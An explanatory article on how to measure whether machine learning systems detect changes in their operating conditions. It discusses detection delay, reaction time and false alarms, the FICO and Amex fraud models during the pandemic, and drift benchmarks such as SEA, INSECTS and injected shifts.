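# Measuring whether a machine learning system notices that its environment has changed

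## What regime awareness is and which quantities measure it

Regime awareness is a machine learning system's ability to detect, without being told, that the conditions it operates in have changed. A model is trained on data from particular conditions, but afterwards customers change their habits, prices move, and sensors age. A model that cannot detect such changes keeps producing answers as if the old conditions still held. Evaluators measure regime awareness by counting how many real changes the system detects, how long it takes to detect and act on them, and how often it raises an alarm when nothing has changed.

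FICO, an American credit-scoring company, supplies fraud-detection software to some 9,000 financial institutions, covering two billion cards. The software scores each transaction from 1 to 999, with higher scores meaning likelier fraud. When the pandemic began in the spring of 2020, shoppers moved online, where fraud had historically been more common. Scores rose, and the software in effect advised banks to decline millions of legitimate purchases. FICO described its response to Reuters in a 2022 story, which Malaysiakini published as *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans*. Automatic alerts notified a team of 20 analysts of the unusual buying. Habits were changing too fast for anyone to rewrite the model, so FICO told its US clients to review and reject only transactions that scored above 900, instead of 850. By FICO's figures, this spared clients from reviewing 67 percent of the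 legitimate transactions above the old cutoff.

Researchers call the transactions, in order of arrival, a stream. The months before the pandemic belong to one regime, a period in which the process that produces a system's inputs, correct answers or feedback stays the same. The move to online shopping is a shift, a change from one regime to another, and its onset is the moment it begins. A detector is any component or behaviour that signals that a shift has occurred, and each signal is an alarm.

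FICO detected the change through the monitoring around its fraud model. The model itself had almost no regime awareness, since it scored a change in shopping as a rise in fraud, but FICO's software and analysts together had a good deal. Anyone who reports a figure for regime awareness therefore has to say which parts count as the system.

### What can change, and how fast

Statisticians describe a regime by a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives how often each combination of an input x and a correct answer y turns up. For a card transaction, x is everything the bank knows about the purchase and y is whether it was fraudulent. The distribution factors in two ways:

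p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

Here p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given the input, and p(x | y) is the probability of an input given the answer. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, classifies shifts by which of these factors change and which stay the same. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with risk decisions such as fraud screening, adds a column for whether anyone can see the shift before the correct answers arrive.

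| What changes | What stays the same | Common names | Example from card fraud | Visible without correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, p(x) | p(y \| x) | Covariate shift, virtual drift | More people shop online, but each kind of purchase is as risky as before | Yes |
| The class frequencies, p(y) | p(x \| y) | Label shift, prior probability shift | Thieves get hold of a large batch of card numbers and fraud doubles, though each fraudulent purchase looks like the old ones | In part |
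| The relation, p(y \| x) | p(x) | Real drift, concept drift | Thieves take to small grocery orders, which used to be safe, while the overall mix of purchases looks the same | No |

Real shifts seldom fit in just one row of the table. Suppose one purchase in a thousand is fraudulent, and some pattern of purchase is fifty times as common among fraudulent purchases as among honest ones. A purchase with that pattern then has a 4.8 percent chance of being fraudulent. If the fraud rate doubles while thieves and customers behave as before, the chance rises to 9.1 percent, so the shift in p(y) has also changed p(y | x). Something similar probably happened to FICO. The inputs plainly changed, but if many more honest customers began shopping online, an online purchase also became weaker evidence of fraud, which is a change in p(y | x). Raising the cutoff was a crude correction for that change.

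Papers also define "concept drift" differently. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, use the term for any change in p(x, y), while *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* uses it only for a change in p(y | x). Two papers can therefore both report how well a detector finds concept drift but have tested it on different kinds of change.

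Shifts also differ in how they unfold. Cerqueira and colleagues give every shift a start point and an end point, and call the distance between them its width. An abrupt shift has a width of zero, as when a bank changes its card terminals overnight and every later transaction comes in the new format. In a gradual shift, the old and new conditions mix for a time, as when customers replace their cards over a year and both kinds stay in use meanwhile. Many authors distinguish a third type, incremental drift, in which the data change a little at every step, the way inflation raises the size of an ordinary purchase. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes gradual drift as two coexisting data-generating processes and incremental drift as one process whose parameters keep changing. Slow shifts of either type can stay below a detector's threshold for a long time.

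In a recurring shift, an earlier regime comes back. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) gives the example of public transport, which people use differently on weekdays and at weekends. Recurring shifts are awkward to score because the evaluator has to decide whether the weekly cycle is a series of regimes or a feature of one. If a detector raises an alarm every Saturday for a year, its 52 alarms count as correct detections under the first interpretation and false alarms under the second.

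### Kriuk's definition and protocol

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, defines regime awareness by three quantities: the detection rate for regime shifts in the system's operating environment, the response latency between detection and a change in behaviour, and the false-positive rate for claimed detections that match no genuine shift. A system has more regime awareness if its detection rate is higher and its latency and false-positive rate are lower.

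Kriuk wants a system to recognise shifts in the data distribution, p(x, y), and also in what a task means, the feedback the system receives and the resources available to it. For an assistant, the meaning of a task changes when users start to mean something else by "a short summary", even if they word their requests exactly as before.

In Kriuk's protocol, the evaluator feeds the system a stream in which some stretches stay within a single regime and others cross from one regime to another, and records the three quantities. The stream must include stretches without a shift because false alarms can only occur there. Without them, a system that raised alarms constantly would look perfect. The evaluator does not tell the system which stretches contain a shift, because otherwise the test would measure only whether the system can read a marker. Kriuk also requires both sharp transitions and gradual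 drift, because a system that handles one does not necessarily handle the other.

Regime awareness is one of four axes in Kriuk's wider scheme. The other three are how few settings a human must choose, how well the system transfers to new tasks, and how far it can reconfigure itself. Together with task performance, these axes form the profile he would use to grade a stage of AI between narrow and general intelligence. His book is a single-author, independently published monograph, and "regime awareness" is its name for something engineers and statisticians already measured.

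Kriuk's definition is a useful checklist, and it rightly requires that nobody tell the system about a change, but it lacks detail as a specification. A false-positive rate is normally the number of false alarms divided by the number of occasions on which an alarm would have been wrong. Cerqueira and colleagues point out that a continuous stream has infinitely many moments without a shift, so those occasions can't be counted. The definition leaves open whether to divide by hours, batches, or the total number of alarms instead, and the choice can change the figure completely. Kriuk does warn that a system that achieves awareness by raising many false alarms will reconfigure constantly and become less stable.

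### Detection delay and reaction time

Kriuk's response latency is a more serious problem. He measures it from detection, so none of his three quantities includes the time between the start of a shift and its detection. A system could miss a shift for three months, raise an alarm, switch to a better model one second later, and have a response latency of one second. Cerqueira and colleagues instead measure the time from the start of the drift to its detection, and don't measure the response to the alarm.

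What matters to the people on the receiving end is how long the system went on acting on conditions that no longer held, and for that the evaluator needs both halves. Call the onset t₀, the first alarm credited to the shift t₁, and the change in the system's behaviour t₂. An alarm earns credit if it falls inside the detection window, a period around the shift that the evaluator sets beforehand. Then:

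- detection delay = t₁ − t₀
- reaction time = t₂ − t₁
- total latency = t₂ − t₀, the sum of the two

American Express faced the same disruption as FICO that spring, and its case shows why one number is not enough. According to Tech Brew's *Amex’s Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021), the company had a new fraud model almost ready in February 2020 and expected to finish the rollout by March, but spending patterns suddenly changed. The detection delay was weeks at most, since the company stopped the rollout that same month. The risk teams put in manual overrides for types of transaction that the old model would probably have flagged. But the modelling team had to overhaul the new model when cloud capacity was so scarce that testing a single idea could take up to a month. The new model went live for 10 percent of cardholders in mid-November and reached all 112 million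 cards in January 2021.

An evaluator who recorded only the detection delay would have given Amex a nearly perfect score, even though a replacement model was still eight months from reaching its first customers. Not all of those months count as reaction time, because Amex had planned the rollout before the pandemic. The case also has two reaction times, a fairly short one until the overrides and a long one until the new model. The measured reaction time depends on which change in behaviour the evaluator counts, so the evaluator has to choose that change before the test.

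Other organisations have the opposite trouble and are slow to notice a problem. Aparna Dhinakaran, chief product officer of the monitoring company Arize AI, said in the same Reuters story that firms do not know of a problem until "a business impact two months down the road". If such a firm then repairs its model in an afternoon, Kriuk's response latency counts only that afternoon and leaves out the two months before the firm noticed.

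An evaluator also cannot always improve the alert and the response to it separately. In *Generalized AMOC Curves For Evaluation and Improvement of Event Surveillance*, Jiang, Cooper and Neill (2009) studied systems that monitor hospital data for disease outbreaks, and they separated the system's alert from the moment at which health officials open an investigation. They added simulated outbreaks to emergency-department records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and compared investigating at the first alert with waiting until the score had been above the threshold two days running. For influenza outbreaks and the detection program SaTScan, the two-day rule led to earlier investigations on average at every false alarm rate they plotted. This is probably because isolated blips no longer trigger investigations, so officials can use a lower threshold at the same false alarm rate, and a real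 outbreak crosses it sooner. An evaluator who timed only the response to the first alert would have rated the two-day rule worse, because it adds a day's wait.

### Older lines of work

The tradeoff between detection speed and false alarms long predates machine learning. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published a scheme for inspecting factory output, the ancestor of a family of detectors that engineers still use. He also introduced the average run length, which is the expected number of articles an inspector samples before taking action. While quality is good, any action is a false alarm, so a long run is better. Once quality has turned bad, the run length measures the delay before anyone steps in, and therefore how much scrap accumulates. Tom Fawcett and Foster Provost brought the problem into data mining in 1999 as "activity monitoring", with applications including fraud,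 network intrusion and equipment faults. Provost (2001), in *Activity Monitoring*, stressed that late alarms can be costly and that evaluators should count false alarms per unit of time. Jiang and colleagues credit the 1999 work for the curve they build on, which plots days to detection against false alarms per year.

Research on concept drift, which developed around prediction from data streams, has its own versions of these measurements. Cerqueira and colleagues list three that Albert Bifet, one of their co-authors, had proposed earlier: the share of drifts a detector misses, the mean time between false alarms, and the mean time from a drift to its detection. The first two correspond to Kriuk's detection rate and false-positive rate, and the third is the half of the latency that Kriuk leaves out. Open-world novelty research, which the US defence research agency DARPA took up in 2019 with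 its SAIL-ON programme, studies agents that act instead of predictors. Experimenters change a game's rules or objects without warning partway through a series of episodes, then record whether the agent notices and how much of its earlier performance it recovers.

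## Why an ordinary test set cannot show it

Most published scores for machine learning models come from a simpler kind of test. Developers set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and count how often it answers correctly on the part they set aside. This part is called an in-distribution test set because it comes from the same distribution as the training data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that a low error on such a set guarantees good performance only on new samples from exactly that distribution. Kriuk goes further, claiming that the test set gives no information about whether the system would have noticed a change. A short argument supports this claim, though Kriuk doesn't give one.

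### Two systems with the same score

A test score is an average over items from the training distribution, P₀. The detection rate and the detection delay depend on what the system does once its inputs start to come from a shifted distribution, P₁, and the test set contains no such inputs.

Suppose two banks run the same fraud model, but only Bank A has attached a detector that compares each day's transactions with last year's and alerts the staff when they differ. On a test set from last year, both systems make the same predictions and get the same score. Then shoppers move online. If Bank A's detector catches this shift and others like it, Bank A's detection rate is 1 and Bank B's is 0. The detection rate therefore cannot be calculated from the score. A bigger test set or a different measure of accuracy would not help, because accuracy is computed from the predictions, which are the same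 for both banks.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, built a very similar case with two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier turns an image into a list h of 1,024 numbers and computes its 18 outputs as Wh + b, where W is a fixed matrix and b a fixed list of numbers. A change δ to h has no effect on the outputs if Wδ = 0, because then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. The experimenters added six such changes, and all 18 outputs stayed the same to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. A monitor that watched a compressed version of the 1,024 numbers detected all six changes, while a monitor that watched five of the outputs detected none. On unaltered images, each monitor raised a false alarm in 1 of 30 windows for one classifier and 2 of 30 for the other. An evaluator could not have learned from accuracy or false alarms which monitor could detect the changes.

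These six changes were artificial, and a hospital scanner is unlikely to produce them. But the monitors also differed on 30 ordinary alterations of the images, such as blur and changes in brightness. The first monitor raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the second in 52 percent.

Systems with equal test scores can also behave differently on other data without being designed to. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. The models did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on tests that went beyond it. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The tests measured performance rather than alarms, but they show that a system's behaviour on P₀ leaves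 much of its behaviour elsewhere undetermined.

An ordinary test set also has no meaningful order. Suppose a bank's data cover six months, with a shift halfway through, and the developers pick their test items at random. Every batch of 100 test items then contains about 50 from before the shift and 50 from after it. The shift has no starting point in the test, so the system has no change to detect and the evaluator can't measure how long detection takes. The order doesn't affect accuracy, which is an average over all the items.

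### What unchanged data can measure

Kriuk's claim holds for detection and delay, but an evaluator can estimate the false alarm rate without any shift. If nothing changes in a stream, every alarm is false, so the evaluator only has to count the alarms. The average run length also comes from unchanged data. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which monitors language models over many turns of dialogue, uses only unchanged streams to set its alarm thresholds. It chooses the most sensitive threshold that keeps the share of these streams with an alarm at or below a fixed limit.

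A test on unchanged data can be enough to reject a detector. In *What Changed?* (2026), DDM and EDDM, two well-known detectors that monitor a model's errors, raised false alarms on unchanged data at every setting tried. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a detector that never raises an alarm would also pass. Page–Hinkley, a detector derived from Page's 1954 scheme, stopped raising false alarms only at a threshold so high that it missed every shift in one family of streams.

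The evaluator should keep the unchanged data in time order. Shuffling spreads the weekend data evenly through the stream, so a detector that would raise an alarm every Saturday in real use may stay silent in the test. The evaluator also has to record the alarms, which an ordinary accuracy test doesn't do.

### Accuracy on the line

The two banks show that a test score doesn't determine the detection rate. It might still predict it in practice, if models that do well on ordinary tests also tend to cope well with change. There is strong evidence for a link of roughly this sort. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and tested them both on data like their training data and on shifted data. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 models trained on the photo collection ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-V2,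 a new set of photos gathered in much the same way, the line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation. For 162 models that classify satellite images, tested on images from later years, it accounted for 98.4 percent. (Both figures apply after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent.)

The line doesn't always appear. Miller and colleagues found an exception in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to spot tumours. Models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent on a new one.

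Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, used the same images and retrained the last layer of existing networks for one to ten passes through the data. For a given network, accuracy at the new hospital often fell as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. They found inverse patterns, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets. This can happen when a cue such as a photo's background is associated with one class in the training data and another class elsewhere. A model that relies more on the cue is then more accurate on data like the training data but less accurate elsewhere. They think earlier studies missed the pattern because the models compared were too similar. The pattern disappeared from their own plot when they kept only the models retrained for ten passes.

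Averaging can hide such failures too. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of examples where higher ordinary accuracy does not predict higher accuracy under the shift. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models and looked for examples that the models with the best ordinary scores got wrong. In some of these groups, models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be less accurate under the shift, and these groups sometimes made up more than half of the shifted test set.

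Even a perfect line relating accuracy before a shift to accuracy after it would not measure regime awareness, because a model can fall exactly on the line without ever raising an alarm. To estimate the model's current accuracy from the line, an operator also needs to know already that conditions have changed, and to what.

Some studies come closer to measuring detection. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) reports that classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy are also better at recognising images from classes absent from their training. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) found the same for classifiers that combine images and text, but no clear relation for models that locate objects in a picture. The object detector with the best ordinary score was the worst at recognising unknown objects. Both papers test single images, not changes over time. *When Successful Strategies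 Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) found that software agents' scores in unchanged environments don't reliably predict how well they adapt.

### Robustness and awareness

Researchers have already made many test sets of shifted data, for example by adding noise to photographs or collecting new data with a different instrument. D'Amour and colleagues say such tests are meant to check whether a model's average performance carries over to the new distribution. That property is robustness, and a system can have it without noticing that the data has changed.

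Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after the arrival of COVID-19 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. They tracked how well a classifier for 14 conditions ranked patients with a condition above patients without it, a standard measure of performance. Performance barely changed during the first wave, so anyone monitoring it alone would have missed the change brought by the pandemic. A detector that compared the images and the classifier's outputs with earlier ones found the change, though with a delay.

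Together with FICO's experience in the same months, this gives an example of every combination:

| | The system notices the change | The system does not notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Performance holds up** | The X-ray classifier with the added detector | The X-ray classifier with performance tracking only |
| **Performance falls** | FICO's fraud model together with its alerts and analysts | FICO's fraud model alone |

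A shifted test set can show whether a system's performance falls, but not whether the system notices the change. Noticing matters when performance falls, because people can only correct for a change they know about, as FICO's analysts did. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, observe that machine learning systems tend to fail without warning.

A robust system that does not notice changes in its environment may do no harm for years, but its performance figures cover only the task it was built for. Kore and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels a new disease as normal because it has no category for that disease. Nor can an evaluator infer robustness from the ability to notice change, or the reverse. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022) stress in *MLDEMON* that inputs can change without loss of accuracy, and that accuracy can collapse without visible change in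 the inputs.

### Unusual inputs and changed regimes

Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection test whether a system flags inputs that "differ significantly" from its training data, as *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) puts it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the task in its most general form as a statistical test on a single sample. The system computes a score φ(x) for the input x and typically flags it if the score falls below a threshold. But a regime can change while each input, taken alone, still looks ordinary.

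An epidemic might raise the share of a clinic's coughing patients who have flu from 10 percent to 30 percent without changing the symptoms of those with flu or those without it. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) study this kind of change, called label shift, in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. No patient would be out of distribution, because the training data contained plenty of people with flu. A single patient would also be weak evidence of an epidemic. A coughing patient would be only three times as likely as before to have unmistakable flu (0.30 / 0.10), and 0.78 times as likely to plainly have another illness (0.70 / 0.90).

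A group of patients is much stronger evidence. Among 100 patients, the clinic expects 10 flu cases before the epidemic and 30 during it. If it raises an alarm whenever a group contains at least 20 cases, it will raise a false alarm for about one group in 500 before the epidemic and miss fewer than one group in 100 during it.

The clinic can do this even if some diagnoses are wrong. Suppose a classifier recognises 80 percent of flu cases and wrongly reports flu in 10 percent of the other patients. The share of patients it labels as having flu then rises from 17 percent to 31 percent, which is easy to detect in a few hundred patients. Lipton and colleagues base a test for shifts on this idea. The test works with inaccurate classifiers as long as the true class frequencies can be recovered given the pattern of errors.

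Shifts in real data can be harder to find. Kore and colleagues artificially raised the share of male patients in their X-ray data, a change that no single X-ray could reveal. Their detector never found the change when it examined 500 images at a time, but with 4,000 it did once the increase reached 40 percent.

The order of inputs can change as well. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a program trained to land a simulated spacecraft. Several were good at finding corrupted sensor readings, but late readings were much harder to detect, presumably because each one was a normal reading from an earlier moment.

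The opposite mistake is also possible. When a customer buys a grand piano by card for the first time, a good out-of-distribution detector should flag the purchase as very unusual. But the bank's customers as a whole are behaving as they always have, so a test of regime awareness would count that flag as a false alarm.

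## Choosing the changes to be noticed and building the test stream

The bank counts an alarm about the grand piano as false because it wants to hear only about changes in its customers as a whole, but a department that checks individual purchases would call the same alarm correct. Any two weeks of real data differ in some way, so whether an alarm is false always depends on which changes it is meant to report. The evaluator therefore has to write down which changes should set off an alarm and which shouldn't before building a stream that contains both.

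### Which changes deserve an alarm

Most operators care about changes that make their system worse, and many large changes don't. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) examined a model that looks for tumours in tissue images. Images from two outside sites both differed greatly from those at the site where the model was in use, but performance fell substantially at only one of them. If a detector raises an alarm at both sites, both alarms are correct if the evaluator counts any large change in the images, but one is false if the evaluator counts only changes that harm diagnosis.

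A list based on harm needs a numerical threshold for what counts as harmful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a model's risk, meaning its average loss, which can be its error rate. A shift counts as harmful once the risk exceeds R₀ + ε, where R₀ is the normal risk and ε is a tolerance. If a fraud model normally gets 10 percent of cases wrong and the bank can tolerate 12 percent, then ε is two percentage points.

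*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) labels a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, because with 1,280 test items a smaller fall could be chance. This threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so with 128,000 items it would be about 0.48 points. The same shift could therefore be labeled harmful in a large study but not in a small one. The calculation is a sensible check that a drop is real, but how large a drop matters depends on the consequences of the errors.

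*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) argues that only a rise in errors should set off an alarm, because nobody has to act on an improvement. This makes sense if alarms are used only to trigger retraining. Ignoring improvements is riskier for a bank that relies on customers to report fraud. If a broken data feed stops those reports, the bank's count of missed frauds drops to zero and the model appears to have improved.

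The list also needs a minimum size of change, since small changes take a lot of data to detect. If a model's error rate rises from 10 percent to 27 percent, about 30 items are enough to put it three standard errors above the old rate. If it rises to only 11 percent, that takes about 8,100 items. An evaluator who wants to test the smaller change has to include at least that many items after the onset. Otherwise, the system will be penalized for missing a change it had too little data to detect.

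*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) includes weak shifts to find out where a detector fails, as well as strong ones to test whether it works under good conditions. It uses data from the online retailer Trendyol and defines two rules for the correct answer, one based on visual similarity and the other on textual similarity. The rules disagree on about 57 percent of rows. The experimenters control how far the switch between rules has progressed in time, what share of the rows it can reach, and how strongly the new rule replaces the old one in those rows. If the switch reaches half the rows and half of those follow the new rule, about 14 percent of the correct answers change.

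A detector can tolerate small, harmless changes and still catch harmful ones. *USAD* (2026) tested this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of similar photographs. At a threshold where only 1 percent of CIFAR-10.1 batches would set off an alarm, two versions of the detector still caught 99.57 and 99.93 percent of batches of images altered to fool a classifier. But the altered images differed from the originals much more than the new photographs did, so the same threshold would miss more harmful shifts if they were subtler.

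### Variation the system should ignore

Some changes are large, regular and expected. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) gives the example of a vision model whose images change every evening. Its training data cover both day and night, so a batch of night images differs from the training data as a whole, and an ordinary detector would raise alarms until morning. Operators often respond by making the detector less sensitive, but then it also misses changes that matter.

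Cobb and Van Looveren instead let the operator name a context that may vary freely, such as the time of day. The detector should ignore any change that the context explains, detect any other change, and give priority to contexts that are common in the current data. A night batch containing only wolves and owls should then not set off an alarm, but owls in a daytime batch should, even though the training data include owls.

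An ordinary test asks whether recent data and reference data have the same distribution P(s), where s is whatever the detector monitors. The context-aware test asks whether P(s | c) is the same in each context c that occurs in the recent data. It works as follows:

1. The detector attaches a context, such as the hour, to every item.
2. It compares recent items mainly with reference items from similar contexts, and averages the differences.
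3. It reassigns the labels "recent" and "reference" at random, many times over, to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the recent batch came from the night, night images keep a higher chance of the label "recent", so the two groups stay as unbalanced as they really were.
4. It raises an alarm if the real difference is larger than nearly all the random ones.

*Context-Aware Drift Detection* reports an experiment in which each reading was the value of the context plus random noise. Even a slight narrowing of the range of contexts moved the false alarm rates of ordinary tests far from their intended values, while the context-aware test kept its intended rate. The context-aware test also detected real changes better than a simpler method that selects matching reference data and then runs an ordinary test.

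Naming a context also determines how to score the detector that raises an alarm every Saturday. If day of the week is a permitted context, all 52 alarms are false, and a Saturday that looks like a Tuesday counts as a shift. But an evaluator can permit too much. If "the share of purchases made online" had been a permitted context in the spring of 2020, FICO's alerts might have counted as false alarms.

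A short list for a fraud model might look like this:

| What happens in the stream | Right response |
|---|---|
| Thieves turn to small grocery orders, and the share of fraud that the model misses rises by two percentage points or more | Alarm |
| The same, but the share rises by less than half a point | No alarm |
| The same, with a rise somewhere in between | Either (the evaluator leaves it out of the score) |
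| Saturday's shoppers replace Friday's | No alarm |
| One customer buys a grand piano | No alarm |
| Fraud reports stop arriving | Alarm, although the model seems to improve |

The piano belongs in the stream as well as on the list, because a stream without oddities would not test whether the system can tell noise from drift. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, point out that the two are hard to tell apart because both appear as behaviour that the system has not seen before.

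### Synthetic streams

A generator creates both the inputs and the rule for the correct answer, so the evaluator can know exactly when the rule changes. SEA is one of the oldest generators still in use. According to *skmultiflow.data.SEAGenerator*, a manual page for the Python library scikit-multiflow, SEA draws three numbers between 0 and 10 for each item. The correct answer depends only on whether the sum of two of them exceeds a threshold, and the third has no effect. The generator creates a shift by changing the threshold.

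The evaluator can calculate how large the shift is. The sum of the two numbers is at most θ with probability θ²/200, as long as θ is no more than 10. The Rust programming library irithyll uses the thresholds 8, 9, 7 and 9.5 in turn. Moving from 8 to 9 changes the correct answer for (81 − 64)/200 = 8.5 percent of items, from 9 to 7 for 16 percent, and from 7 to 9.5 for about 21 percent.

Two other generators, Sine and Agrawal, appear in many studies. In scikit-multiflow's description, Sine generates points in a square and labels each by whether it lies below a curve such as y = sin(x). Reversing the rule changes every correct label, which is as severe as a shift can be. Agrawal generates fictional loan applicants and labels them as accepted or rejected using one of ten rules. MOA, a widely used program for stream experiments, lets the user choose two of these rules and set the centre and width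 of the switch between them.

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) object in *CaDrift* that SEA and Sine draw each item independently of the one before. Real prices and sensor readings tend to resemble the ones just before them, so a model's errors come in runs, which can look like a shift. A detector that does well on SEA may therefore raise many more false alarms in real use.

Barboza and colleagues built a generator that links the features in a chain of causes and effects and lets noise carry over from item to item:

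Nₜ = ρNₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here Nₜ is the noise at time t, εₜ is a new random amount, and ρ sets how much of the previous noise remains. Changing the function that links a cause to its effect produces a shift. The generator can also give a small share of items odd values, like those from a failing instrument, which a detector should ignore. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* fitted this generator to real electricity data. The distance between the synthetic and real streams stayed fairly constant over time, but the synthetic stream did not fully reproduce the seasonal pattern.

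### Real streams and the INSECTS data

Realism isn't a problem with real data, but usually nobody recorded when conditions changed. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, reviewed more than 150 papers and found that the field had relied on about 15 real datasets. Researchers often took a fall in accuracy as proof of a shift, although noisy data or a poorly fitted model can also lower accuracy. Lisboa de Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues note that there is no consensus on whether two popular datasets, Forest Covertype and Nebraska Weather, contain drift.

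The Poker-hand dataset can't contain any changes, because its hands come from an ordinary deck of cards and the odds in poker are fixed. Souza and colleagues found that in the original order, a program that always repeats the last correct answer is right 43 percent of the time, as one would expect from chance. In the version that MOA distributes, it is right about 75 percent of the time, because the hands are in a different and unexplained order.

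Repeating the previous correct answer also works well on the Electricity dataset, where the task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall. It gives 85.3 percent accuracy, while a classifier paired with the drift detector DDM got 81.2 percent. High accuracy on this stream is therefore weak evidence that a system copes well with change.

Souza and colleagues responded with INSECTS, a set of real data streams in which they controlled the changes. Mosquitoes fly through a window of infrared light, and a sensor records the flicker from their wings. In most of the streams, the task is to identify each mosquito's sex and which of three species it belongs to, which gives six possible answers. Temperature affects how fast the wings beat, so the team varied it between 20 and 40°C in climate chambers over about three months. They then arranged the records by temperature and removed the temperature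 from the data.

The smaller of the two abrupt INSECTS streams has 52,848 records. It starts at 30°C, falls suddenly to 20°C, jumps to around 35°C, and then changes suddenly three more times. The published change points are records 14,352, 19,500, 33,240, 38,682 and 39,510. The last two are only 828 records apart, so a slow detector may still be reacting to the first when the second arrives. In other INSECTS streams, the temperature rises slowly, repeats a cycle, or alternates between two values for a while.

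These shifts affect the task. In a test at six temperatures, separate classifiers for each temperature averaged 90 percent accuracy, while a single classifier for all six temperatures reached 84 percent.

Souza and colleagues warn that some people might call the data "semi-real" because the team arranged the order by hand and shuffled similar records. The team also varied the mix of species and sexes over time to imitate natural rhythms of activity, but the annotated change points follow only the temperature. A detector's response to a real change in the mix may therefore count as a false alarm.

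It is unclear whether one INSECTS stream contains drift. The text says that the stream's 905,145 records are in uniformly random order and must therefore be free of drift, but a table in the same paper lists changes throughout. Seven detectors raised between 0 and 444 alarms on this stream, all of them false if the order is random.

A few streams can support almost any conclusion, whatever the source of the data. Souza and colleagues showed this by comparing DDM with CUSUM, another well-known detector, on three groups of three real datasets. The classifier paired with the detector was more accurate with DDM on one group, more accurate with CUSUM on another, and about equally accurate with either on the third.

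### Injecting shifts into real data

Cerqueira and colleagues take real data and add the shift themselves, which gives them realistic inputs and a known onset. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Shuffle the dataset. Any shift that was already in it then spreads evenly through the whole stream.
2. Draw an onset at random, between 50 and 80 percent of the way through. The stretch before it gives the model time to learn and gives the detector time to raise false alarms. The stretch after it leaves room for a late detection.
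3. Transform the items that follow the onset. The model predicts the answer to each item and then learns from it, while the detector usually monitors the model's errors.
4. Repeat the procedure 50 times, each time with a new shuffle and a new onset.

They used seven datasets and four transformations, each in an abrupt and a gradual version. That makes 2,800 runs for each detector.

| Transformation | What happens after the onset | What changes |
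|---|---|---|
| Class prior | Items of one class drop out with a fixed probability | The class frequencies, p(y) |
| Label swap | Items of one class receive the label of another, and their inputs stay the same | The relation, p(y \| x) |
| Feature permutation | The columns trade places in a fixed random order | The inputs, p(x), and usually the relation too |
| Feature filtering | Items drop out if a randomly chosen numeric feature is above its earlier median | The inputs, p(x) |

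In the gradual version, the transformation applies to each item with a probability that rises in a straight line:

p(t) = (t − onset) / width

The probability is 0 at the onset and 1 when the shift is complete. Cerqueira and colleagues used widths from 500 to 2,500 items, depending on the dataset.

Some software uses an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. *GradualDrift* in CapyMOA, a newer Python library, does so by default, and scikit-multiflow's *ConceptDriftStream* also has such a curve. On CapyMOA's curve, the probability that an item comes from the new regime is 12 percent at the official start of the shift and 88 percent at the official end. With a width of 2,000, about 63 items from the new regime arrive before the official start. A sensitive detector could react to these items and raise an alarm so early that it counts as false.

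Shuffling removes old shifts, but Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that it also removes all patterns in time. In the Electricity data, predicting the previous label again would be right only about 51 percent of the time after a shuffle, down from 85 percent. Without those patterns, the false alarm rate measured in the test is probably too low.

Shuffling can also make shifts harder to detect, because it blends all the old regimes into one. The mosquito classifiers did worse when they had to handle all temperatures at once. The base learner, the model whose errors the detector monitors, may likewise make more errors before the shift begins, so a further rise would stand out less.

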